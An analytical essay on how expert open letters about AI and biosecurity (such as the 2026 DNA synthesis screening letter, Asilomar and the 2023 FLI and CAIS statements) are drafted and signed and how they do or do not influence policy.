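# Expert statements on AI and biosecurity: how they are drafted and whether they change policy

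## What counts as an expert statement, and what counts as influence?

An expert statement is a public text in which named specialists jointly describe a risk or ask for action, speaking for themselves and not for a government. Physicists wrote them about nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, molecular biologists about genetic engineering in the 1970s, and biologists and AI researchers now write them about AI applied to biology. On 4 June 2026 the chief executives of four commercial rivals, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, signed the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Together with dozens of biologists, former national security officials and DNA manufacturers, they asked the United States Congress for a law requiring companies to check what synthetic DNA they sell, and to whom. How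 often do such requests work?

Peter Gleick, a climate and water scientist who has testified at nearly 40 state and federal hearings, writes in *From Scientists to Policymakers* that whether open letters are useful, or only make the signers feel better, "cannot be known for sure". He sees them as a tool for people with little political power, since scientists are few, rarely rich and often badly connected. The outcome is sometimes clear, as when seventy Manhattan Project scientists petitioned President Truman in July 1945 not to use the atomic bomb and the United States dropped two in August. Most cases are less clear, partly because people use "influence" for anything from a newspaper headline to a federal law. Gleick's doubt is reasonable for influence in that loose sense, but too strong for narrower questions that anybody can check, such as whether a senator quoted a letter.

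### Synthetic DNA, dual-use research and biological AI tools

A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA can order it online by sending the sequence to a company that builds the molecule. According to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), a report from a consortium of engineering biologists, short pieces can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world and gene-length pieces in about a week. In synthesis screening, the company checks an order before supplying it, comparing the requested sequence with sequences of concern and confirming that the customer has a legitimate use for the material. The signatories of the June 2026 letter also want companies to keep records so investigators can trace a dangerous product back to the order.

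Screening in the United States began as a voluntary practice. Manufacturers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to run common checks, and the US Department of Health and Human Services issued recommendations in 2010. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist who later signed the June 2026 letter, gives an estimate that consortium members hold 80% of the world market, and infers that about one order in five goes unscreened. The inference is rough, because market share may differ from share of orders and some companies outside the consortium may screen too. But it explains why people who approve of the voluntary system still want a law.

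Dual-use research has legitimate aims, but somebody could also use its results to cause harm. The kind of harm that concerns experts has changed over the decades. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter to the journal *Science*, warned that bacteria altered with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms, might accidentally escape from the laboratory and spread. Recent statements mostly concern deliberate misuse. The difference affects what a statement can sensibly ask for, because careful scientists can prevent many accidents by agreeing on precautions among themselves, but a person who intends harm will ignore the agreement.

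Biological AI tools are AI systems trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological parts. These tools and the general chat systems that most people know raise separate worries. The *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, a July 2025 text from a forum convened by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, describes both. AI can lower the barriers to causing harm by supplying knowledge and troubleshooting help, and it can raise the ceiling on harm by making possible designs more dangerous than anything in nature. The June 2026 letter focuses its case on the lowered barriers. It points out that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields, and it concedes that the evidence on present-day threats is "genuinely mixed".

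The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, has no inspection body, so its member states can strengthen it only by agreeing to do so at their meetings. Convenors of statements therefore try to be present where those meetings take place. For instance, NTI held *A Call to Action* (2025), an event about the July 2025 statement, at the Palais des Nations in Geneva alongside a BWC working group.

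### Neighbouring kinds of text

Several kinds of documents resemble expert statements but are not. One is the intergovernmental declaration, such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, in which states agree on a text that usually has no legal force. Scientists may have contributed many of the ideas, but it is the governments that make the commitment.

A commissioned scientific assessment answers a question set by a customer who is waiting for the result, whereas people who write an open letter choose their own question and then have to find readers. The US Department of Defense, for example, asked the National Academies for a study of AI and biosecurity, and *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, from the Institute for Protein Design, describes the resulting 110-page report, published in 2025. Having a customer gives assessments an advantage, and it is easy to credit a letter with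 what an assessment did. *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, from the Institute for Progress, recounts that a government advisory board recommended building infrastructure for synthesis screening, and that the industry founded its consortium and the health department wrote its guidance afterward.

Companies also publish their own commitments, which management adopts and can revise. When protein designers released a joint pledge on responsible AI in March 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind were not among the early signers, and Google referred GeekWire to the company's own AI principles. By April 2025, two people from Google DeepMind had signed the researchers' pledge.

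A lobbying letter, which presses the case of a single interest, is harder to distinguish from an expert statement. For example, the first 69 signatories of the June 2026 letter include four executives of Twist Bioscience and three of Ansa Biotechnologies, both of which make synthetic DNA. Yassif notes that screening is a growing burden on manufacturers as the price of DNA falls, so a company that already screens would gain from a law that imposes the same cost on its competitors. The AI companies have an interest too, because the law they ask for would place duties on DNA sellers but not on AI developers. But the list also includes academic biologists who do not sell DNA, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil* and is a well-known sceptic about claims for AI. The organisers wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", and the range of signatories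 supports this. It seems right to class the letter as an expert statement with some interested signatories, and to consider their interests when weighing it.

Another clue to whose interest a statement serves is its convenor, the person or organisation that starts it, chooses the drafters and invites the signatories. In June 2026 the convenors were two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation, which Fortune (2026) describes as conservative-leaning, and the nonpartisan Institute for Progress.

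Several texts sit on the border:

- The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA came from a committee of the National Academy of Sciences and had an official endorsement, which makes it look like an assessment. But eleven scientists signed it by name and promised to hold back from certain experiments themselves. It belongs with the expert statements.
- In 2024 a biosafety working group issued the Global Health Security Agenda's *APP3 Statement on the Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). The group draws its members from countries and non-governmental organisations, and no individual signed. This is closer to an intergovernmental text.
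- Two officers signed the *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, one for the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and one for NTI, after unofficial talks between American and Chinese specialists. They spoke for organisations, though not for governments.
- Helena, an organisation that convenes leaders on global problems, gathered a group for two and a half days to discuss biosecurity and AI. The resulting "Chairperson's Statement" has one author, Mark Dybul, and nobody can tell from its form how much of it the other participants would sign.

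The signatories of the protein designers' pledge, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments* (2024), asked little of governments and mostly bound themselves. Among other things, they promised to buy DNA only from companies that screen. Biologists have long regulated themselves in this way. *Guiding Ethical Principles in Engineering Biology* (Mackelprang et al., 2021) cites the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, a 2015 meeting in Napa on genome editing and a 2017 set of principles on gene drives as models for its own code. These texts count as expert statements here because named specialists act jointly, but it would be odd to call one a failure for producing no law.

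### Five levels of influence

"Influence" covers at least five different results, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

1. Attention: people with power notice the statement. On 24 June 2026 Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) quoted the letter on DNA screening in a letter of his own to the White House science office.
2. Agenda: a body with the standing to act takes up the question as its own business. Biologists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards of recombinant DNA, and the committee behind the 1974 letter was the result.
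3. Wording: officials put the ideas or phrases of a statement into a policy text. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* describes the conference's guidelines as the model for those of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).
4. Binding rule: a law, a regulation or a condition of funding obliges people to comply. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a screening bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in February 2026, would be one if Congress passed it.
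5. Changed practice: people in laboratories and companies do something differently. A protein designer who signed the 2024 pledge and then moved her orders to a supplier that screens would be a small example.

A statement can succeed at one level and fail at the next because different people decide each step, and some steps are much harder for them to take than others. A senator can quote a letter in a few lines, but putting its subject on an agenda takes committee time. Officials who draft a policy can borrow an alarming sentence from the letter and leave out the duty it called for. A binding rule needs votes and gives opponents a reason to organise, and if it passes, somebody still has to enforce it. One signatory of the June 2026 letter argues in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a rule without audits or penalties is in effect still voluntary.

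Influence does not have to move through these levels in order, however. Practice can change first, and a rule may only confirm it. The 1974 letter appealed directly to scientists to postpone their experiments, a moratorium (an agreed temporary halt to a defined kind of work) that needed no law. DNA manufacturers began common screening before the health department had written any guidance. Reaching a level also does not show that the statement was the cause. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill, whose date Mint reports in *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*, came four months before the June letter, so the letter cannot be why the senators took up screening.

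It is also easier to tell whether a statement has failed when its request is specific. In June 2026, the signatories asked Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory "this session", which is easy to check. In July 2025, the signatories called on governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to develop "governance mechanisms, technical guardrails, and other approaches", which almost any activity would satisfy. NTI put more specific proposals, such as financial incentives for adopting safeguards, in a separate announcement under its own name, *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. Vague wording probably makes it easier to get people from Beijing, Lagos and Washington to sign the same statement.

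### Statements on genetic engineering and on AI in biology

The number of signatories changes over time because organisers keep lists open. UW Medicine, in *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, reported more than 100 names on the protein designers' pledge at its launch, and the list had 186 in April 2025. The June 2026 letter had 69 names when it was reported by NSCEB (2026), the national commission on biotechnology that advises Congress, and has since grown to 127. Although affiliations appear beside signatories' names, both UW Medicine and NTI specify that signing does not imply endorsement by the signatory's institution.

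The Asilomar entry has no signatory count because the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) lists no signatories. It reports what "the participants at the Conference agreed". The five organisers give their names in the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. The date of the 1973 letter comes from Hans Kornberg (1974), a British biochemist who was impressed enough by the letter to bring it before two committees.

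| Date | Statement | Convenor | Signatories | Addressee | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September 1973 | Letter of Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll | Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids | 2, for the meeting | US National Academy of Sciences | Consider the hazards of recombinant DNA |
| 26 July 1974 | Letter of Berg and colleagues | Committee of the National Academy of Sciences | 11 | Scientists worldwide; director of the NIH | Defer two types of experiment until the hazards are clearer |
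| February 1975 | Asilomar summary statement | Organising committee of five | None listed | Researchers and responsible agencies | Match containment to estimated risk; defer the most dangerous experiments |
| 8 March 2024 | Protein designers' pledge | Institute for Protein Design | More than 100 at launch; 186 by April 2025 | The protein-design community | Buy DNA only from companies that screen; evaluate software for risks |
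| July 2025 | Statement of the AIxBio Global Forum | NTI | More than 35 at release; 43 later | Governments, industry, academia, philanthropy, civil society | Develop governance and technical guardrails |
| 4 June 2026 | Letter on DNA synthesis screening | Foundation for American Innovation; Institute for Progress | 69 at release; 127 later | US Congress; also the states | Make screening and recordkeeping mandatory |

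## How is an expert statement drafted and signed?

Most people who sign an expert statement had no part in writing it. Two statements about AI from 2023 show how this happens, because the organisers and several journalists described how they were produced. In March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another non-profit, published a 22-word sentence calling for the world to make the risk of extinction from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

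### From idea to release

Whoever starts a statement chooses its subject. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he initiated the sentence on extinction. He said that the topic had been taboo for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers. Other people in AI would have picked another subject. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), critics accused FLI of putting imagined apocalypses ahead of present problems, such as racist or sexist bias in AI systems.

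Funders probably have the most influence at this point, since they decide which convenors can afford to organise letters. Reuters first called the Musk Foundation FLI's primary donor and later corrected this to a major donor. Elon Musk also signed the pause letter, though Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads FLI, said Musk had no role in drafting it. That may well be true, but a donor can also influence which letters get written by funding organisations whose views he shares.

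A small group then writes the text. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) that its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the heads of several AI non-profits and experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. Some groups do far more work at this stage. The scientists who warned in 2024 about mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, wrote a 299-page technical report to accompany their warning. But usually, the people consulted on a draft can get a sentence changed, while those who come later can only decide whether to sign.

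Convenors approach well-known people first, because later invitees look at who has already signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reports that CAIS first shared its one-sentence statement with a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a neural-network pioneer who had left Google that month to speak more freely. The statement then went to the major AI companies, where some employees signed. An early invitee like Hinton has some bargaining power, because losing him would hurt the effort.

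Once the first people have signed, the convenor can't change a word without asking them all again. The convenor can still explain the text, but explanations add content. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, objected that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". FLI replied in its FAQs that the limit could depend on the amount of computation used in training. The signatories had not agreed to that, and FLI itself noted that the FAQs did not necessarily reflect their views. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further, putting the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed that AI deserves priority alongside nuclear war, which is weaker than claiming that the two risks are similar in size.

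Drafters can also add authority to a statement by citing people who never sign it. The FLI letter cited 12 pieces of research, and Reuters found four experts who were unhappy with how it had used their work. Tegmark replied that citing someone only means claiming their support for the sentence that carries the citation. Citations normally work this way in scientific papers, though newspaper readers may not know it.

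False names can appear on an open letter when signatures are not properly checked, as happened with FLI's. FLI had shared the letter under embargo, asking recipients not to publicise it before a set time, but somebody posted it on social media early and people began adding names that were not their own. Gorrell reports in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Bill Gates both appeared near the top of the list. FLI removed the two names and said that it had tightened its vetting, but Altman's name then reappeared, followed by the rapper Ja Rule's. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* adds the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who publicly said that he did not support the letter. FLI stopped displaying new names until its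 checks caught up.

Several people who work in AI told Gorrell that the false names made them distrust the whole list, although Musk, Bengio and others really had signed it. CAIS avoided this problem two months later by confirming its signatories through email or personal contact. FLI now describes a more careful procedure too, with email checks, filters for spam and duplicates, and staff review of every published name. It labels signatories "verified" if it has contacted them directly or they have declared their signature in public.

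The convenor also picks the date, ideally one when readers are already thinking about the subject. The pause letter came out about two weeks after GPT-4. CAIS released its one-sentence statement in the same month that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all of them signatories, met President Biden to discuss regulation. Signatories have the least control at this stage, because they have already signed the text and the convenor decides what news it will appear alongside.

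### Three ways of drafting

Both 2023 texts were offered for signature with their wording already fixed. This method is quick, and nobody can weaken the wording, but the convenor mostly learns of objections when people refuse to sign or when newspapers report them afterwards.

A group can instead negotiate a text at a meeting, as the participants at Asilomar did in 1975. Participants can then propose changes to sentences they dislike, and those who stay to the end have at least heard the arguments. The people who were invited and those who redraft the text between sessions have the most power over what it says. If the meeting ends without an agreed text, the chair can write one alone, as happened with Helena's statement on biosecurity and AI.

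The third method is an assessment by a panel. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 Bletchley summit, and Bengio chairs it. For the first full edition, in January 2025, he led 96 experts, including an advisory panel with members nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The experts kept full discretion over the content. Panels have a great advantage over the writers of open letters because they can report disagreement. If half the members think a risk is near and half think it is remote, they can write that and all still sign.

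Governments have more influence over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. They nominate authors, though the IPCC's leadership selects them. They also send written comments on the draft of each Summary for Policymakers, then approve the summary line by line.

### Whose comments do IPCC authors accept?

In the working paper *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) studied all 4,954 written comments that governments submitted on the draft summary of the 2022 report on reducing emissions. Research assistants compared the draft with the revised version and coded whether the report's authors had incorporated each comment and whether they had deleted anything in response. For example, the authors deleted the word "potential" at India's request, but did not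 replace "plant-based diets" with "low carbon options" as Argentina had asked.

Each paragraph of the summary cites the chapters it rests on, so Crippa and Bayer could identify the authors responsible for answering a given comment. They calculated what share of those authors worked in the country that had sent the comment. They excluded editorial comments, comments from the European Union, and comments that raised several points or concerned several passages, leaving about 3,640.

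The authors incorporated 31% of these comments, and 8% led to a deletion. To isolate the effect of nationality, Crippa and Bayer modelled the chance of acceptance as the sum of a constant for the commenting country, a constant for the passage, and a coefficient multiplied by the share of compatriots among the responsible authors. The two constants account for some governments writing better comments in general and some paragraphs being easier to change. Each additional percentage point of academic compatriots raised the chance of acceptance by about 0.7 percentage points. The predicted chance was 43% for a country with no academic compatriots on the team and 63% for one that supplied about a third of the team.

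Crippa and Bayer argue that academics favour their home government for career reasons, not because it pressures them. A report that highlights their field may bring funding to the field and appointments to them. Two thirds of the former IPCC authors they surveyed agreed that the reports affect national research strategies. They also point out that authors from ministries, companies and other non-research bodies showed no significant favouritism, although direct pressure should affect ministry staff most. But the estimate for non-researchers is 0.5 points per percentage point, the same as for researchers as a whole, which weakens this last argument. The estimate is just less precise, probably because there are few such authors.

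An experiment in the same survey did not reproduce the effect. Crippa and Bayer showed 167 former authors six invented draft statements, each with an invented government comment, and attributed half of the comments to the respondent's own country. Academics showed no preference for their home government's comments, and the 19 non-researchers were nearly 20 points less likely to accept them. Crippa and Bayer suggest that real authors can justify a change by pointing to the underlying report and can attribute the decision to their team, whereas the respondents could do neither. They say they arrived at this explanation after seeing the result.

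Both results could also arise because a country with strong energy research will probably supply more authors for the energy chapter and send better comments about energy. The model adjusts for countries and for passages, but not for a country's strength on a particular topic. So the study has found a real pattern in which countries get the changes they ask for, and favouritism is one plausible cause. The amount of government influence is less doubtful, because authors worked well over a thousand government comments into a draft of about 40 pages before the line-by-line session began.

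### Breadth against detail

A convenor who offers a fixed text has to decide how much to put in it. Suppose that 95% of invitees accept each clause, that people sign only if they accept every clause, and that objections to different clauses are independent. The share who sign a text of *n* clauses is then 0.95ⁿ, which is 95% for one clause, 86% for three and 60% for ten.

The independence assumption is wrong because people's objections come from their general outlook. Somebody who thinks the risk of AI catastrophe is overblown will dislike most of the clauses in a letter about it. Suppose a tenth of the invitees are sceptics who each have an even chance of rejecting any clause, while the rest accept everything. Each clause is still acceptable to 95% of invitees. At the other extreme, each clause may offend a different group, such as companies for one clause and their critics for the next.

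| Clauses | Independent objections | Each clause offends different people | All objections come from the sceptical tenth | Share of the sceptics who still sign in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 3 | 86% | 85% | 91% | 13% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% | 90% | 0.1% |

When the same people raise most of the objections, a long text loses far fewer signatures than the simple calculation predicts, but it loses nearly all of the sceptics. This is a problem if the convenor wants to persuade doubtful readers, because a sceptic's signature sways them more than another believer's. The loss is also hard to notice because the list of signatures is still long.

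The calculation also treats all clauses as equally acceptable, which they rarely are. A single demand that half of the invitees reject loses more signatures than ten mild clauses that people object to independently. Finding the clause that people can't accept may therefore matter more than cutting the number of clauses.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, had a similar trade-off in mind in 2023. He told Roose that CAIS kept the sentence short to unite experts who disagreed about the nature of the risks or how to prevent them, and that it did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". On the simple calculation, a statement with 30 clauses would keep 21% of invitees. More than 350 people had signed by the day of release, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

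FLI's letter asked for much more. According to Fortune (2023), it called for a verifiable pause but didn't explain how anyone would verify it. It also called for governments to impose a moratorium if companies refused to pause, and for research to shift toward making existing systems safer. FLI counts six further proposals on governance, for a total of about ten requests. The letter attracted many more signatures, but few from people at the leading AI companies.

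This is what we would expect from the trade-off, but it is only weak evidence for it. The pause would have lost the leading companies money and perhaps their lead, whereas agreeing that reducing extinction risk is a priority required nothing of them. They would probably have been just as unwilling to sign a one-line letter asking only for the pause. FLI and CAIS also recruited signatories differently, and CAIS released its statement after the pause letter had made the subject easier to discuss. The evidence that objections cluster is better, because some people did not sign even a single mild clause. CAIS noted that Meta's leaders had not signed, and LeCun was missing from both lists once FLI had removed the false entry.

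### What is a signature evidence of?

The calculation above assumes that people sign only what they fully accept. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), checked this for the pause letter in *Why They're Worried*. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. Their paper was coursework without peer review, and they acknowledge that their sample was small and biased.

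Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that you weigh up such a document, and that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

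The signatories agreed that AI development was moving too fast and that the free market could not be trusted with it, but their reasons for signing differed. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious or to get regulators' attention, and others wanted to alert the public. Their worries ranged from misinformation and job losses to the treatment of the low-paid workers who label training data.

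The finding on the pause itself should be treated with some caution, because Struckman and Kupiec spoke to people in April and May, when it was already fairly plain that no pause was coming and easy to say one had never expected it. Musk said in June that he hadn't thought anyone would agree to the pause but wanted to put his view on record (Fortune, 2023). Even Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down. All of them had some reason to play down a request that had failed. But Vardi's and Baeza-Yates's objections to the text don't depend on hindsight in the same way, and they are hard to explain if signing means agreeing.

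If many people sign in Rosman's way, adding clauses loses fewer signatures than the calculation suggests. But a signature that someone would have given with or without a clause is no evidence that they support it. A government official who reads that more than a thousand technologists want a verifiable six-month pause would therefore be misled. It would be safer to conclude that they were worried enough about the speed of AI development to sign a letter that Elon Musk also signed.

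Even a vague statement can be useful for some purposes. Hendrycks told Roose that people in AI wrongly believed that only "a handful of doomers" worried about extinction, when many worried in private. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble to the CAIS sentence also said that it was kept short to overcome the difficulty of voicing such concerns. If researchers keep quiet because each thinks he is nearly alone, a list of several hundred names corrects that mistake, even if the sentence is loosely worded. A nervous graduate student who sees Hinton's signature knows that she can raise the subject without being thought a crank.

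This reply seems right, but it supports only the claim that many respected people share a concern. It doesn't show that most experts do, because a list of signatories doesn't show how many people were asked. Three hundred and fifty names could be nearly everyone CAIS approached or a small fraction of them. A survey of a defined group, such as all the authors at a major conference, can measure how common a view is, but it lacks the public commitment that makes a signature newsworthy. Convenors could partly fix this by publishing how many people they invited and how many declined, but they have an obvious reason not to, since a well-known person's refusal would then become part of the story.

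## How does a statement reach the people who make policy?

A signed statement has no authority of its own, so someone with authority must take it up. This can happen by at least six routes. Some go through a parliament or ministry, and others through a funding agency, a journal or a profession. Convenors often try several at once.

### Six routes

The most obvious route is to ask a legislature or a minister directly. An assistant decides whether to pass the statement on, the politician takes up the request, and then colleagues or other departments have to agree. The request often fails before the politician has read it. The Manhattan Project scientists had to send their petition to President Truman through official channels because their work was secret. The general in charge of the project held on to it for days, and Truman probably never saw it. The bombing of Hiroshima is therefore poor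 evidence about whether the scientists' arguments could have persuaded him.

Funders and journals can impose a request without any law, because researchers need grants and publications. Scientists first have to persuade an agency or a group of editors to make the request a condition of funding or publication. In 2004 a committee of leading medical editors announced that their journals would publish a clinical trial only if the researchers had entered it in a public register before enrolling patients. Three years later, Congress made registration a legal duty for many trials. Unlike most people who make such requests, the editors could enforce theirs themselves. This route usually fails with people whom the condition doesn't reach, such as a company that wants neither grants nor publications.

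A profession can also write rules for itself and wait for officials to adopt them, as biologists did after Asilomar. Members agree on a standard and use it long enough to show that it works, and officials then copy it instead of drafting their own. But officials can treat a working voluntary standard as a reason not to legislate. In June 2026, federal law still did not require the DNA manufacturers' shared checks.

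Scientists can reach policymakers formally through advisory bodies and national academies. A panel studies a question and reports, a department responds, and officials turn the advice they accept into policy. In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they went ahead, and recommended a national board to advise on dual-use research. The health department announced such a board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), the same year.

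The Fink committee quickly got its subject onto the government's agenda. But the NSABB could only advise, and advice given this way tends to stall before the department responds. In 2007 the board proposed a system for overseeing dual-use research. In March 2012, during a public dispute over two bird-flu studies, the government adopted an oversight policy for the research it funds.

Some signatories and convenors go on to advise governments or work for them. Signing makes a specialist better known, an official who needs expertise appoints her, and she can then work on the policy directly. For example, Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had worked on arms control with other scientists in the 1950s, became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961 and argued for a ban on nuclear tests. Unlike someone who has only signed an open letter, an adviser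 can be in the room when officials draft a text. But her influence lasts only as long as the job, and her new employer may expect her to defend its existing policy. The statement's contribution is also hard to judge, because the official might have appointed her anyway.

Finally, convenors can appeal to the public through the press. Journalists report the statement, readers worry, and politicians respond to their voters. Research findings can have the same effect. After two chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans could damage the ozone layer, many Americans stopped buying the sprays, well before a federal ban in 1978. More often, press coverage ends before officials have drafted anything. Publicity can also make less public ways of reaching policymakers harder to use. *How to win friends and influence people* (Stoutenborough, Bromley-Trujillo and Vedlitz, 2015) cites research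 that found scientists had more difficulty discussing climate change with policymakers as the subject became more prominent.

### Uncertain officials and the experts they consult

The political scientist Peter Haas thinks that when experts can use these routes depends largely on whether officials understand a problem well enough to know what they want. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expertise and international policy, Haas (1992) uses the term "epistemic community" for the specialists those officials consult. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical policy project.

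The process begins when officials are uncertain, often after a crisis has disrupted their usual practices, and ask specialists what is going on. The specialists give them an interpretation rather than raw data or guesswork, and it can change what a government believes its interests to be. If some of the specialists take posts in ministries or international secretariats, their view of the problem can outlast the crisis.

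Haas separates epistemic communities from other groups by asking whether the members share values and whether they share beliefs about causes:

| | Shared causal beliefs | No shared causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| No shared values | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, agencies and their coalitions |

A statement's signatories may fit any of these categories. Those interviewed about the 2023 pause letter agreed that the issue was urgent but not on what would go wrong, so they look more like a social movement than an epistemic community. Haas adds that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. This standard is demanding, and signatories rarely say what evidence would change their minds.

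If Haas is right, a statement should get as far as the wording of a policy, or a binding rule, when officials are unsure how a danger works, the signatories agree about its causes, and some of them hold official or advisory posts. If respected experts contradict one another in public, the statement should get no further than attracting attention or reaching the agenda, because Haas observes that officials then tend to settle the matter on political grounds. It would count against him if a divided group with no insiders won a binding rule because of its statement, or if unsure officials ignored a united and well-placed group, though the second would count less if powerful interests opposed the group. Haas accepts that power limits what experts can achieve, and one study in his collection found that experts could agree only on matters removed from political conflict.

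The main objection is that officials may choose experts who already agree with them. Policy would then match the advice even if the advice had changed nothing. Haas accepts that politicians sometimes consult experts to justify a decision, or to have somebody to blame if it goes badly. He replies that experts consulted for these reasons may still move policy toward goals the politicians did not have at first. That can happen, but to show it in a given case we need evidence of what the officials wanted beforehand.

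Research since 1992 has done little to settle the matter. Cross (2013) writes in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that the idea has developed little since Haas's collection, and that most of the research is on single cases and on groups of scientists. If researchers tend to pick cases in which experts were prominent, they will miss experts whom nobody consulted.

It is also unclear how united a group has to be. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) credits an American epistemic community with a key role in the international development of nuclear arms control, but describes it as several factions that found common ground against their rivals. If such a loose alliance counts as an epistemic community, almost any group that succeeds could count as one. Testing Haas's prediction fairly therefore requires judging how far the signatories agreed before looking at what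 they achieved.

### Problems, proposals and political opportunity

John Kingdon, another political scientist, puts more weight on timing. He developed his theory from a study of health and transport policy in the US federal government, and published it in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (Kingdon, 2013, in its updated edition). He describes three streams that mostly flow independently of one another:

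- In the problem stream, officials notice a few of the many things that are going wrong, often after a striking event.
- In the policy stream, specialists propose solutions and modify one another's ideas, until some of the ideas seem workable and acceptable.
- In the political stream, the public mood, pressure from interest groups or a change of government gives officials a motive and an opportunity to act.

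Policy changes markedly when the three streams meet during a brief window of opportunity. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that most windows close before anyone uses them. Attention can shift within days, but a workable proposal takes much longer to develop, so it usually has to exist before the problem becomes urgent. Kingdon, quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*, writes that successful advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". The NSABB's 2007 proposal fits this description because it was available when the bird-flu dispute made officials want a policy.

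On this view, a statement should change policy if it offers a proposal that officials could adopt at once and an accident, a scare or a change of government has just made them want one. The number and fame of the signatories should matter less. A statement that only raises an alarm can still draw attention to a problem, but officials will then adopt whatever proposal is most readily available, which the signatories may not like. Kingdon would be wrong about a case in which officials adopted a detailed request although nothing had made the problem urgent or the politics favourable.

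Kingdon's claim that ideas need a long period of preparation is more doubtful. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, compare it with Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's finding that policy sometimes changes radically and fast when an issue moves to officials less committed to the existing approach. A new agency might therefore be receptive to a rough proposal even if the established one would take years to get used to it.

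Kingdon's theory also explains agendas better than it explains laws. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis write that joining the streams puts an issue on the agenda. Adoption is a further step, and Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, asks separately why governments never adopt some of the policies on their agendas. A well-timed statement might still get no further than a committee hearing.

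The main objection to Kingdon's theory is that it is too easy to apply after the fact. Whenever a policy has changed, a researcher can find a problem, a proposal and a political opportunity, and conclude that a policy window had opened. Cairney and Jones point out that researchers can produce a publishable case study after reading a couple of chapters of Kingdon's book, without testing a hypothesis. They cite a review of 311 applications of the theory, which found that most used his ideas superficially. They then examined 41 articles, mostly from a list compiled by a leading expert on the theory, and found that few of even these engaged seriously with wider policy theory.

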